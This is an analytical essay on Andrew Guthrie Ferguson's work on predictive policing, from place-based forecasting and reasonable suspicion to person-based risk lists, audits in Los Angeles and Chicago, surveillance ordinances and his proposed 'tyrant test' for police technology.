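# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's "Policing Predictive Policing" and the Regulation of Police Algorithms

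## Police prediction as Ferguson found it in 2017

Predictive policing is the use of data and algorithms to estimate where crime is more likely, or who is more likely to be involved in it, and to direct police accordingly. Police made such estimates long before they had software. Patrol officers have always watched particular corners, and for much of the twentieth century police stations kept push-pin maps of the day's crimes. In the 1990s, under New York's CompStat system, commanders had to answer for the crime figures in their districts. By about 2010 university researchers, and soon afterwards companies, were offering maps of the blocks where a burglary was most likely that day, or lists of the people most likely to shoot someone or be shot.

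Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, an American law professor, has written about these tools since their first trials. He was once a supervising attorney at the Public Defender Service for the District of Columbia, which represents defendants who cannot pay for a lawyer (IEET's podcast interview notes, *Andrew Ferguson on Predictive Policing*, 2017). He now teaches at George Washington University. His publications range from a 2008 article on "high-crime areas" to a 2025 article on police reports written with AI (GW Law, 2025).

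In *Policing Predictive Policing*, Ferguson (2017) criticized police for adopting forecasting tools before assessing them, a pattern he described as "invention first, then adoption, and finally assessment only after the fact". He cited a 2012 survey of almost 200 police agencies, 70% of which planned to start using the technology, or use more of it, within two to five years. In slides titled *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, he attributed the demand to budget cuts, political pressure and the lure of "objectivity". He wanted departments to answer nine sets of questions before buying a system, but he did not ask for a ban and saw "no real hope of going back".

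Ferguson also thought the word "prediction" overstated what the software could do, and suggested, a little cynically, that vendors benefited from the misunderstanding. The software ranks places or people by risk, so "risk forecasting" would be more accurate. Ferguson compares it to a local weather forecast, which can be useful even if it is wrong on a given day.

### Why a patrol map matters to a stranger

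A map that directs police patrols becomes more than an internal police matter when an officer in a marked area has to decide whether to stop someone. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches and seizures. Before police may briefly stop a person, they need reasonable suspicion, which means suspicion based on specific facts they can state that the person is involved in crime. The standard comes from *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 Supreme Court case in which an officer named McFadden had watched John Terry and two associates pacing outside a store.

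Ferguson (2012), in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, opened with a parking garage in California. Software had forecast car thefts there, police staked it out, and they arrested two women who had been peering into car windows. One had an open warrant and the other was carrying drugs. Without the forecast, Ferguson wrote, it was arguable whether peering into cars was reason enough for a stop. (His footnote adds a local newspaper's account that officers first stopped the women under a parking-lot trespass law, so the example works better as a hypothetical than as a precedent.)

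Ferguson argued that a forecast is "never enough alone" to justify a stop, but that courts would let it count as a "plus factor", one circumstance among all those a judge weighs. An officer would still have to see something that fitted the forecast, such as a screwdriver in someone's hand where the software predicted car theft, or a large duffel bag where it predicted burglary. He also wrote that for a stop inside a small forecast area, police "may actually need less corroboration in their observations". If courts accept that, the same behaviour can be lawful grounds for a stop on one block and not on the next, and the person walking there has no way of knowing which block the software has flagged.

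Arcila (2014), in *Nuance, Technology, and the Fourth Amendment*, agreed that courts would probably go this way but thought they should not. Suspicion ordinarily rests mostly on what a particular person has already said or done, whereas a forecast concerns what may happen in an area. An officer who relies on a forecast therefore starts with less evidence, and Arcila would ask for more corroboration. He also pointed out that the *Terry* standard covers only completed felonies and imminent crime. Three months is presumably too long a window for "imminent", but nobody has settled whether three weeks, three days or three hours would do. He preferred to use forecasts to decide where an officer spends time watching, and to keep them out of the legal grounds for a stop.

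In practice an officer may find it hard to separate the two. NPR Illinois (2013) followed Seattle officer Philip Monzon into his forecast box, a city block near the waterfront with parking lots, where the forecast included car theft. He passed a green Honda and paused because the man inside seemed to be ducking. Perhaps any officer would have paused, but Monzon had arrived with car theft already in mind.

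Three years after the garage article, Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, turned from places to individual people. He argued that reasonable suspicion is a "small data" doctrine, which courts built around officers who know almost nothing about the strangers they watch and so have to point to something the stranger did. Facial recognition and linked databases let an officer identify a stranger and learn about him within seconds. Ferguson retold *Terry* with a modern McFadden who looks Terry up and finds past convictions, a drug addiction and a link to a violent local gangster, all of which were true of the real Terry but unknown to the real McFadden. Ferguson thought that these facts might not justify a stop by themselves, but that combining them with Terry's pacing outside the store would make suspicion easier to find and probably more reliable. He still worried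 that a rule meant to restrain stops would restrain very little once an officer could find something specific to cite about almost anyone.

### Predictive Policing 1.0: burglary and car crime

Ferguson sorted the tools of his day into three generations. The first, which he called Predictive Policing 1.0, forecasts where property crime will occur. It took shape in Los Angeles under Police Chief William Bratton, who had championed CompStat in New York. Academics including Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler worked with the department on an algorithm, then founded a company, PredPol, to sell it.

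The software takes in the time, place and type of past crimes and marks boxes on a map, usually 500 feet by 500 feet (about 150 metres a side), each with a predicted type of crime and a day, sometimes an hour. Officers visit the boxes when they are not answering calls. In Santa Cruz, officers picked up the maps at morning roll call. Alhambra, another Californian city, put the maps on in-car computers that refreshed every five minutes. Some Los Angeles patrol cars carried GPS devices that logged "time in the box".

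The designers had good reasons to confine themselves to burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims usually report these crimes, so police know roughly how many there are and can tell when the number changes. The designers could also build on existing research, which had mainly found that after one burglary, nearby homes face a higher risk for a few weeks, known as the near-repeat effect. One study that Ferguson quotes found that the risk rose within 400 metres and usually stayed higher for a month before returning to its previous level. The burglar may return to streets he now knows, or tell friends about them. Or the houses may share a weakness, such as the same back door or a lack of passing police, that would have attracted burglars anyway.

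Either way, the risk is tied to the place and lasts a short time, so a patrol might help. A car thief wants a dark, isolated lot with an easy way out. A police car in the lot deters the thief while it is there, and better lighting or a guard might deter theft for longer. The theory best fits crimes of opportunity, which offenders abandon if the setting is wrong.

The boxes sometimes fell in unexpected places. Popular Science's *The Santa Cruz Experiment* (2011) describes a ride-along with a senior officer named Clark through a forecast zone of dog walkers and retirees, an area many of his officers would not normally pass through on a day shift. Most break-ins happen while people are at work, and Clark said the map had him looking at front doors and front yards. Departments that used the boxes reported falls in crime, but the few controlled trials up to 2016 had more mixed results.

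### Predictive Policing 2.0: robbery and shootings

Predictive Policing 2.0 applies place-based prediction to violent crime. It is again based on the premise that something about a place raises the risk, and there is decent evidence that this is true of violence. In Boston, researchers found that fewer than 5% of street corners and block faces produced 74% of shootings between 1980 and 2008. In Los Angeles, by one estimate, 58% of gang crimes took place within two blocks of a gang border.

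Knowing where violence has clustered over decades is not enough to tell police where to send a car tonight. PredPol compared about 38,700 gun crimes in Chicago from 2009 to 2011 with the homicides of the same period. It reported that the risk of gun homicide rose within a half-mile radius of a handgun crime for 30 to 100 days afterward. That area is as large as nearly ninety of the boxes used to predict burglary. Ferguson remarked that most experienced officers could name the areas likely to see shootings over the next three months, and noted that nobody had firmly shown a near-repeat effect for violent crime.

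Researchers at Rutgers University developed risk terrain modelling, which starts from the current features of a place, whereas PredPol starts from recent crimes. The analyst identifies the features associated with a given crime, maps each one as a layer, and overlays the layers to see where the features are concentrated. For armed robbery, the model uses a spot's distance from seven kinds of location, or their density around it: banks, universities, public transport stops, bars and strip clubs, fast food and entertainment businesses, streets with a drug trade, and streets where people sell sex.

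Most of these factors attract people who make good targets for robbery. In a year-long study in Newark, New Jersey, the risk of robbery rose by 2.3% with each additional factor. A city can also act on such a map without police stopping anyone, for instance by changing whatever makes people easy to rob at a bus stop.

For shootings, the model uses rather different inputs, including past shootings and gun robberies, the locations of drug arrests and gang activity, and the home addresses of people on parole for violent or drug-dealing offences. Its predictions here therefore depend on past crime and on where police have chosen to make drug arrests. They also depend on where particular people live, though the output is still a map. Ferguson disclosed that he had been an unpaid consultant, for "a handful of brief consultations", on a federally funded study of risk terrain modelling, and that he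 had no part in developing the technique.

HunchLab, a product of the Philadelphia company Azavea, combines the two approaches. It uses baseline crime rates and near-repeat patterns along with socioeconomic factors, the season, the day of the week, holidays, sporting events and the weather, and a machine-learning algorithm updates the forecast for every shift. A search this wide will find patterns that no criminologist proposed. For example, the Marshall Project's *Policing the Future* (2016) mentioned that aggravated assaults in Chicago fell on windier days and that thieves in Philadelphia stole cars more often near schools. Near-repeat burglary has a proposed explanation in how burglars behave. Without one for the correlation with wind, it is harder to know when that correlation will stop holding.

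### Predictive Policing 3.0: people

In September 2015, Joh wrote in *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment* that programmes alerting police to suspicious persons had not yet become part of ordinary policing. But several cities were already ranking or mapping people, which Ferguson called Predictive Policing 3.0. He traced it to two sources. Public health researchers had found that gun violence is concentrated in a small part of the population, among people who often know one another, and software firms had learned to chart terrorist networks by linking names, addresses and phone numbers.

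Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, known as the heat list, ranked people with criminal records by their estimated probability of being involved in a shooting or murder. According to the police department's order, the inputs included the person's criminal history, whether their offending was increasing, and the record of violence among their criminal associates. A high rank could mean a likely gunman or a likely victim, because the model treated both as a "party to violence". A detective, a social worker and someone from the community, such as a pastor or a football coach, would then visit the person at home with a letter, or officials would call the person in to a meeting. Ferguson describes this design as a public health approach.

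In Kansas City, analysts built a network starting with suspects in murders, shootings and other serious assaults. They went through every formal police contact with these suspects to find people whom police had arrested or stopped with them, then repeated the step for those associates to add a third layer. Someone in that outer layer could be there because an officer once stopped him with a man whom another officer had once stopped with a suspect. Police invited more than 120 people, and 38 came to the first meetings in April 2013. There they heard that further violence would bring certain and severe punishment, and that job training, education and drug treatment were available. The punishment could indeed be severe. A federal prosecutor described a man in the programme who received fifteen years in prison after police caught him with a bullet in his pocket.

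New Orleans worked with Palantir, a company that had built data systems for intelligence agencies. Its network analysis covered feuds, retaliation, drugs and gangs, and identified about 3,900 people, or 1% of the city, as the highest-risk group. According to Palantir, analysts could find 35% to 50% of likely shooting victims within that group. The city planned to use the results to investigate people and to connect them to services. Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) took less of a public-health approach, although its founding metaphor compared police removing violent offenders to surgeons removing tumours. It produced "Chronic Offender Bulletins" on named individuals, which officers used for surveillance and investigation.

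### What a burglary map cannot vouch for

As Ferguson read them, none of these programmes gave police legal grounds to stop or arrest anyone, but they determined who got police attention. He objected that the case for using them this way rested largely on work about burglary. Enthusiasm for the burglary maps had helped to promote lists of people, "despite a lack of equivalent empirical testing". The near-repeat studies are about houses, so they provide no basis for predicting whether a man whom police once stopped with a suspect's friend will shoot somebody.

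A mistaken prediction about a person also has different consequences from one about a place, since it can bring a detective to someone's door instead of wasting part of a patrol shift. Ferguson therefore argued that correlation might be enough to justify sending out a patrol car, but that a person's name appearing in a prediction should not by itself be enough to start an investigation. He allowed that a looser standard might do if the only consequence were an offer of help, which was not the case in Kansas City. He also cited someone from the industry, PredPol's co-founder Brantingham, who had called "person-centric" models problematic because of their higher margin of error and their capacity to legitimise profiling by race, gender and class.

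The distinction is sound but less clear-cut than it looks, as Ferguson's own garage example shows. An officer sent to a box will look at whoever is there. If courts follow Ferguson's 2012 reading of the law, the officer may also need to see less before stopping them.

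## Nine questions to answer before adopting a prediction tool

In Part III of his article, Ferguson looks for weak points in prediction systems, much as police use place-based prediction to find weak points in a neighbourhood, such as an unlit car park, and act before a thief does. He sorts these "vulnerabilities" under nine headings: data, methodology, social science, transparency, accountability, practical implementation, administration, vision and security. He suggests responses to each, and writes that a community or administrator without an answer to all nine "cannot responsibly move forward".

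### Data

Forecasts start from crime reports, and the people who write and store those reports make mistakes. An officer may swap two digits in an address, someone merging two databases may create a duplicate entry, and someone clearing out duplicates may delete the record of a real crime. Correcting the record in one database may leave the same error in every other database that copied it. Some errors are deliberate. Auditors found that police had manipulated New York's crime figures.

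Much crime never enters police records. According to the US Justice Department, about half of crimes with a victim go unreported. The gap is far wider for crimes that nobody has a reason to report, and Ferguson cites an estimate that police detect between one in 200 and one in 500 retail drug deals. Towns with small forces may also record too little crime to forecast from, and 74% of the nearly 18,000 state and local agencies in the US have fewer than 24 officers. Ferguson thought the existing data might be useful only in large cities.

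What police choose to record is also biased. If they concentrate patrols in Black urban neighbourhoods, they make more arrests there, and the arrest figures then seem to justify the patrols. Hanni Fakhoury, a civil liberties lawyer whom Ferguson quotes, said that an algorithm lets police "launder" a belief about young Black people on Chicago's South Side by saying that the decision came from the software.

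PredPol replies that it uses reported crimes, not arrests, and that householders report burglaries whether or not police are patrolling nearby. Ferguson agrees that crime reports are probably less biased than arrest records, but says the two sometimes overlap. When an officer catches a man breaking into cars, the arrest also produces a crime report, which exists because the officer was on that street and found that man suspicious. The size of this effect depends on what share of car-crime reports begin with an officer, and Ferguson gives no figure. He also mentions that people who distrust the police report fewer crimes, a separate problem that PredPol's reply does not address. A map of reported burglaries can therefore miss burglaries in the places where relations with the police are worst.

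Ferguson concedes that none of this necessarily makes the software worse than what it replaces. Officers without a map have the same biases, and supporters can fairly argue that data might reduce those biases or, at worst, leave them unchanged. He does not make the same concession for person-based prediction, where he calls it "unacceptable" to let biased data justify a loss of liberty.

Ferguson's first remedy is for police to admit that the data contain errors. Vendors have little reason to encourage this, since a system with known flaws is harder to sell. He then recommends routine checks of the inputs, training for the officers who enter them, and devices that automatically log the time and location of an incident. Even with these measures, he expects the data to be imperfect.

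### Methodology and social science: the Los Angeles trial

Ferguson asks separately whether a tool's results hold up statistically (methodology) and whether research supports the theory behind it (social science), but the same few studies bear on both questions. Early claims of success mostly came from police departments and vendors. In a blog post, for example, PredPol reported a 29% drop in crime in the Foothill division of Los Angeles. Philip Stark, who chaired the statistics department at Berkeley, said of such claims that comparing a city with itself "means nothing", because crime in any city goes up and down from year to year.

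The best early evidence comes from a controlled trial by Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, two of whom had co-founded PredPol. Their program gives each box on the map a risk score:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$$

Here μ is the box's steady background rate, estimated from the past year's crimes. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the box, where t_i is the time of that crime. The parameter θ sets the size of the boost, and ω sets how quickly it fades.

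In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the program and a police crime analyst each picked twenty boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which map officers got each day. The researchers scored each set of boxes only on days when officers had the other map, so that patrols could not lower its score by deterring crime there. That left 117 days for the program and a different 117 for the analyst, though Ferguson's summary reads as though both ran over a single period of 117 days. The scores below are the share of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars that fell inside the boxes.

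| How the boxes were chosen | Crimes inside the boxes |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.0% |
| Map of the last three days' crimes | 1.8% |
| Crime analyst | 2.1% |
| Map of the last seven days' crimes | 2.9% |
| Algorithm | 4.7% |

Ferguson objected that beating an analyst proves little, because nobody has shown that analysts can predict crime. Brantingham, a co-author, answered in an email that analysts are the professional norm. Critics of the team's earlier work had said that an algorithm might beat another algorithm but never a human expert, so the team tested its algorithm against human experts.

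Both have a point. A department deciding whether to buy the software needs to know if it beats the department's own staff. But the Southwest analyst did no better than a simple map of the past week, so 2.1% is easy to beat. The algorithm also beat the simple maps, but it used a year of data and they used only a few days. Its boxes moved slowly, with 62% still in place after thirty days. Some of its advantage may come from the longer period of data, which a department could get from an ordinary map of last year's crimes. Stroud, in *Does predictive policing actually work?*, mentions a French researcher who replicated the study and found that police could match the results by sending officers to ordinary hot spots.

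A tool that predicts crime accurately may not reduce it. Ferguson's account of the paper by Mohler and colleagues omits its field trial, which covered three Los Angeles divisions and 510 days. On days with the algorithm's map, each additional 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the map's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. Mohler and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%, compared with no patrol in the boxes. On days with an analyst's map, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing research at George Mason University, rates the trial "very rigorous" and the practice "effective".

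That rating looks generous. Officers went to the boxes when they had time, and they have more time on quiet days, so part of the link between patrol minutes and low crime could come from low crime leaving more time for patrol. The difference between the algorithm's effect and the analyst's is well within the margin of error that the paper's figures imply. Foothill used each map for 62 days, and recorded 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm picked better boxes than the analysts did, but weak evidence that giving officers its map prevented more crime.

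### Shreveport and Chicago

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own model and tested it for 29 weeks in 2012. RAND, a non-profit research institute, evaluated the results. Three districts, chosen at random from matched groups, received maps of blocks where the model predicted a property crime in the coming month, and overtime money to patrol them. Three control districts also ran overtime patrols, but sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. Property crime fell from the same months of the previous year by about 40 offences per district with the predictive maps and about 24 without them. The difference was not statistically significant.

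The experiment therefore compared two kinds of map, and provides little evidence about whether extra patrols work. It was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. The monthly meetings where commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never took place, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, while effort was high, two of the three districts had 35% less property crime than their controls. RAND treats this result as worth testing, since nobody can tell whether the maps, the tactics or the extra hours were responsible. Officers on a ride-along looked at a new map and said they already knew the hot spots, which had barely changed from month to month. CEBCP rates this study "rigorous", with "no evidence of an effect".

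For person-based prediction, Ferguson relies on a different RAND study, which evaluated the first version of Chicago's heat list. The researchers found that being on the list made people neither more nor less likely to be shot, but that listed people were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police seldom followed up with the promised letters and social services, and used the list more to find suspects. The department replied that the criticism was out of date because it had since changed the algorithm.

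Ferguson describes the finding as "no predictive accuracy", but the passage he quotes is only about what the list did for the people on it. A list can identify the right people and still protect none of them if nobody offers them help. According to police figures, 78% of the 64 people shot over the Memorial Day weekend in 2016 were on the list. It is hard to judge the list's accuracy from that figure without knowing how many names it contained, since a list of everyone in Chicago would have included all 64.

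### Why a small error rate can produce a bad list

Ferguson warns that nobody can interpret an error rate without the base rate, which is how often the predicted event occurs in the whole group. He gives no worked example, so suppose that 100 people in a city of 100,000 will shoot someone next year. A tool flags half of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It has then flagged 1,049 people, of whom 50 will shoot someone.

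The tool wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 people, or 999. It also flags 50 future shooters and misses another 50, so about 5% of the 1,049 people it flags are future shooters. If the city had 1,000 future shooters instead, the same tool would flag 1,490 people, of whom 500, or roughly a third, would be future shooters. The share would be higher only because future shooters would be more common.

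Still, a flagged person in the first city is almost fifty times as likely as the average resident to shoot someone. That could be a good reason to offer him a job placement, since a mistake would do little harm, but it is a very bad reason to treat him as a suspect. Ferguson notes that many police forces do not know the base rates for the crimes in question. Those forces cannot do this arithmetic.

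On methodology and research, Ferguson advises cities to check a vendor's claims independently before buying, as San Francisco did when it turned PredPol down over doubts about its effectiveness. They should not assume that a result from sprawling Los Angeles will hold in high-rise New York. He also wants more trials, which he expected federal and philanthropic money to fund.

### Transparency

Officers usually cannot tell how the software produced a forecast, because the mathematics is difficult and the code is often a trade secret. The vendor also has a strong incentive to publicize good results. People outside the department know even less. If a database contains a mistake about someone, that person may have no way to discover the mistake or learn who should fix it.

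Ferguson asks for an independent audit of the whole process, including how officers collect the data, how the software analyses them and how the department maintains them. Professional data analysts would do the work, and outsiders would test the algorithm. He wants independent auditors because police audits of their own DNA databases and stop-and-frisk records have had mixed results. He does not explain how a city would get a vendor to let auditors examine its code, though a city probably has the most leverage before it signs the contract.

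Ferguson also wants departments to publish a measure of success and train their staff in what auditors will check. The measure could be a target for reducing crime, a comparison with an analyst's predictions, or a designated official's judgement that the programme had met its goals. The official's judgement is a weak test if that official bought the system.

### Accountability

Publishing information does not by itself give anyone the power to act on it. Ferguson uses "accountability" to mean that citizens can hold decision-makers responsible, and he saw few ways for them to do so. Politicians tend to leave police strategy to the chief and judge the result by whether crime went up or down. American law also gives people few grounds to challenge a choice of tactics in court. Even the major lawsuits over stop-and-frisk in New York challenged its racially unequal effects, not the decision to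 use it.

Software is also hard to evaluate because vendors keep updating it. By the time researchers finish evaluating one version, the department is using another. Ferguson's example is Chicago's reply to RAND that its study had evaluated an outdated version. The reply may well have been true, but a department can give it after every bad result, which would make it impossible to show that any tool had failed.

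Ferguson suggests that police publish their predictions after using them, which would help with this, although he does not present it that way. Anyone could then compare last month's map with last month's crimes, even if the software that drew it no longer exists. A department could still claim that the new version was better, but it would have to explain the old version's record, and the public could later check the new one too. This would be harder for lists of people, since publishing names would itself do harm.

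Ferguson does not give community input its own heading among the nine. He raises it here, when he suggests that departments share their figures with "the larger community" as well as with city officials, and when he briefly mentions other scholars' proposals for making police answer to residents. In the conclusion, he writes that either "a community or administrator" must be able to respond to the nine vulnerabilities. Read literally, the "or" means a police administrator could answer all nine questions without asking any residents.

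### The other four: practice, administration, vision and security

Practical implementation concerns what officers do with a forecast. San Francisco's police technology chief, Susan Merritt, had heard that many Los Angeles officers were patrolling only the red boxes, and that the department had to come up with the slogan "Think outside the box". A criminologist worried that young officers would exaggerate the danger of a marked area. In two Shreveport districts, officers used minor violations, most notably of a local ban on walking in the street where there is a sidewalk, to justify stopping people and running their names through databases. Some officers thought relations with residents improved, and said that people had started waving at patrol cars. In other forces, veterans ignored the maps. Ferguson proposes closer supervision and more training, including on bias.

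Under administration, Ferguson discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and "disregard or not search for contradictory information". When commanders do this, it helps sustain a feedback loop in which patrols produce records that send more patrols to the same place. Ferguson responds that commanders can now watch the data and adjust in real time. This is his least convincing answer, because it gives more computer output to people who already trust it too much.

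Ferguson uses "vision" to mean the purpose of predictive policing. Police may only push crime around the corner, and the money might do more good if spent on schools, jobs and housing. He replies that software can follow crime to the next block, and that even delaying a crime can matter. By one estimate, a third of shootings are retaliation for earlier ones, and some of those might never happen if a police car gets in the way that night. A city can also ask why the software keeps flagging the same area. His most original suggestion is to map the police as well, using GPS records to show where officers were when a crime took place. Similar analysis could identify warning signs of misconduct.

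Security is the most familiar of the nine questions. A burglary map contains little private information, but a system that ranks people may hold addresses, dates of birth and the names of gang associates. Outsiders can break into the system, and officers can misuse their access. Ferguson recommends encryption, access controls, logs of who looked at what, and deleting unneeded data.

### No pass mark

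The list is thorough, but it is hard to see how any police force could fail it, because Ferguson sets no standard for an acceptable answer. For example, a council that wanted the software could cite the randomized trial in Los Angeles, in which the algorithm beat the analyst two to one, while a council that did not want it could cite the trial's 346 crimes against 347. Ferguson does not say which council would have answered the social science question properly.

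Ferguson uses two standards. For maps, he often asks whether the software is worse than ordinary policing, and allows that it may not be on bias and error rates. For lists of people, he asks whether the prediction is good enough to justify what police will do with it, regardless of how they worked before. Both standards are reasonable, but a tool can meet one and fail the other, and a city can't tell from the nine headings which to apply.

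Ferguson also doesn't say who should judge the answers. In practice that leaves the police department, which usually wants the tool, or the politicians, who by his own account tend to defer to the department. He sets no penalty for a system without good answers, concluding only that it "remains open to criticism and challenge", which is also true of most things police do.

Perhaps this asks too much of a law review article. Ferguson told Stroud he hoped it would be "handed to mayors and city council members" when someone proposed buying a system. A list of questions is useful for that purpose even without a marking scheme. A council member with no training in statistics can ask what the vendor compared its results with and how many names are on the system's list.

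## Ferguson's later proposals: audits, public approval and the tyrant test

In his other work, Ferguson repeatedly asks who should check a police department's answers and what power they should have. Between 2016 and 2026, he moved from asking governments to correct their records to asking lawmakers to assume that whoever holds the records will abuse them.

### Better records and public meetings

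In *Policing Criminal Justice Data*, Logan and Ferguson (2016) wrote about single entries in government databases, which they called "small data" to distinguish them from huge collections. Correcting these entries would improve forecasts, but a wrong entry can do harm without any forecast. If a court cancels a warrant and nobody deletes it from the database, an officer who looks up the man's name at a traffic stop will reasonably arrest him on a warrant that is no longer valid. Logan and Ferguson objected that governments rarely have to account for such errors and that the people harmed have few legal remedies, which leaves departments with little reason to look for their mistakes.

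*The rise of big data policing* (Ferguson, 2017) set out questions for police chiefs to answer about their tools and proposed public "surveillance summits", where residents could discuss those tools with the police. Ferguson also argued for "blue data", meaning data used to examine police conduct, which extends his idea of using GPS records to map officers as well as crimes. The summits include residents in the process, which the nine questions did not guarantee, though a public meeting alone cannot cancel a contract.

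He also expected little from the courts. In *Illuminating Black Data Policing*, Ferguson (2018) called the future of Fourth Amendment law "uncertain, dark, and distorted", repeating his 2015 article's concern that the old rules were inadequate for big data.

### What the audits found in Los Angeles and Chicago

Auditors then examined the programmes of two of the cities that had gone furthest with person-based prediction. In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, Ferguson (2021) used the results to argue that trusting the police had failed.

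In Los Angeles, Operation LASER chose its "chronic offenders" with a points system. At first, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun and any violent crime on record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. Because the bulletins gave officers a list of people to seek out, being on the list could lead to more contacts and raise a person's score.

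After activists protested and petitioned, the inspector general of the city's Police Commission reviewed the programme. Some areas had not used the points and had instead taken names from detectives and patrol officers. The database held 112 people with a score of zero, 37 of them listed as active. Among people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. Nearly a tenth of the chronic offenders had no recorded police contacts, while several had between 20 and 45. Training was often informal, and staff rarely updated the information.

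Ferguson's summary is harsher than the passages he quotes. He writes that 44% had "only one or zero arrests", but the inspector general counted only arrests for violent crime. He also writes that the programme encouraged unconstitutional stops. The quoted passage criticizes vague guidance, which told officers that they could stop a listed person and that the stop should be legal "in many situations". The guidance was bad, but the passage contains no finding that officers made illegal stops.

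The inspector general also reviewed PredPol, the burglary and car-crime map that Los Angeles had by then used for most of a decade. The records of how long officers had spent in the map's boxes contained so many apparent discrepancies that the office could not determine whether the software had reduced crime.

Chicago's heat list began with about 400 people and grew to more than 300,000. If it was already that long in 2016, the police claim that 78% of one weekend's victims were on it means little. RAND, which had evaluated the first version, later reviewed the department's newer data tools, including a revised version of the list. The model predicted risk over the next eighteen months, and updating it took months and sometimes years, although a feud can turn violent within days. The department still had no specific plan for the people with high scores.

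Both cities ended their lists, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, citing its budget. Ferguson says in his text that the audits led to the closures, but concedes in a footnote that "the link is not causal" and that the closures only came after the audits. The audits probably gave officials a respectable reason to do what protesters were already demanding. The audits did not stop either department from trying something similar. The Los Angeles police plan for 2019 to 2021 called for more hot-spot analysis and data-driven patrols. In Chicago, the RAND review that criticized the list approved of the department's camera and data centres, which kept expanding.

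An audit can also leave out the most important question. ShotSpotter, a company whose street microphones detect gunfire, hired the Policing Project at New York University to examine its system's effect on privacy. The auditors recommended keeping audio for 30 hours instead of 72 and not telling police where the microphones were, and the company eventually adopted their suggestions. But the auditors did not examine the system's accuracy, or what happened when officers arrived in a Black or Latino neighbourhood expecting a gunman. Ferguson, who was an unpaid affiliate of the Policing Project but did not work on the audit, accepts that companies could use audits like this to make a product look respectable.

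### Asking the council first

An audit usually comes after a department has bought the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has led a campaign for local laws that require police to get permission from an elected local body, usually the city council, before they adopt a surveillance technology. Its model bill also requires a report on the likely effects, a policy on use, public hearings and yearly audits. Ferguson supported this approach and urged Washington, DC, to regulate police technology. By 2021 more than twenty jurisdictions had adopted some form of democratic check, a tiny share of those with their own police.

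Seattle passed its law after the city had acquired drones and a camera network without proper public notice. City departments must now write an impact report on each new tool, hold public meetings and get the council's approval. The law also covers tools already in use, which gave the city a long list to review. It hired a chief privacy officer and specialist staff, but the work still fell well behind. The council has the final vote, but the specialists largely shape the debate because they do most of the analysis.

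Oakland created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission after residents objected to a planned surveillance centre. Its members have worked on rules for licence-plate readers, drones and devices that track mobile phones, and the city now requires public approval for new surveillance tools. The city also banned facial recognition on the commission's recommendation.

New York's law requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but it does not give the council a vote on whether the police may use it. The police published policies for dozens of tools they had kept secret. Advocacy groups complained that the drafts were poor, and Ferguson writes that the law has no real means of enforcement.

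Some activists think such laws make matters worse. Hamid Khan and Peter White have argued that police surveillance is beyond reform and that cities should abolish it. The objection is that having a procedure for approving tools implies that some of them deserve approval, and that once a council has voted, the police can say the public agreed. Ferguson acknowledges that regulation "may actually encourage the development of surveillance". In reply, he points to Oakland, where a body set up to advise on surveillance rules ended up recommending a ban. He also notes that in Los Angeles, which had no such law, campaigners got rid of one vendor but the police kept the power to hire another.

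The objection is strongest against New York's law. Publishing a policy means some paperwork and embarrassment for the police, but they can keep the tool. The objection is weaker where a council can reject a tool, as long as councils sometimes do. Oakland's ban is the clearest rejection in Ferguson's account, but he doesn't say how often councils approve or reject tools. If they approve nearly everything police propose, Khan and White are right about those cities too.

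### Assuming the worst about whoever is in charge

Ferguson concludes that none of the existing approaches is good enough. Most cities trust the police by default. Few outsiders can evaluate the software, politicians have long wanted police support at elections, and purchasing rules are so dull that hardly anyone pays attention to them. He calls the use of policies, impact reports and audits the "technocratic" approach. He considers it an improvement, but a council can do little if the police ignore the rules, and the people writing them are mostly lawyers and technologists from elite institutions, including himself. He calls the case for a ban the "trap" approach, because its supporters see any new police tool as a trap for the poor and minorities. He replies that anyone who wants police to investigate even violent crime still has to decide which tools they may use.

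His alternative, the tyrant test, starts from the assumption that a ruler who abuses power will get hold of the technology. Lawmakers then work backwards to the protections people would need. He takes the idea from the history of the Fourth Amendment. In the American colonies, British customs officers used general warrants, which allowed them to search almost anywhere. After the Civil War, Southern police enforced the Black Codes, which restricted where freed slaves could go. In both cases the officers were acting lawfully, so Ferguson does not think it enough for a legislature to authorize a tool. He is not asking courts to find the test in the Constitution. He wants legislatures to write its safeguards into ordinary law:

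- Police may not use a surveillance technology until an elected body has specifically authorized it.
- Police must follow public rules on training, accuracy and use, with audits before and after they adopt the tool.
- A judge must approve its use in an investigation, on at least probable cause, a higher standard than reasonable suspicion. For some tools, police would also have to be investigating a serious violent felony and to have tried other methods first.
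- People can sue when police break the rules. The law would pay for their lawyers and remove the immunities that usually protect officials.
- A panel of local residents, perhaps 23 people chosen at random like a jury and advised by experts, can refuse to have the tool in its area.
- The tool's supporters must show before adoption that it does not discriminate by race, and auditors must check again afterwards.
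- Some information stays out of reach even with a warrant. Examples are the documents on a home computer and what a smart speaker hears in the living room.

The last safeguard goes back to *Entick v. Carrington*, a 1765 English case in which government agents ransacked a dissenter's house for seditious writing. Ferguson reads the judge as condemning the search of private papers in itself, however valid the warrant.

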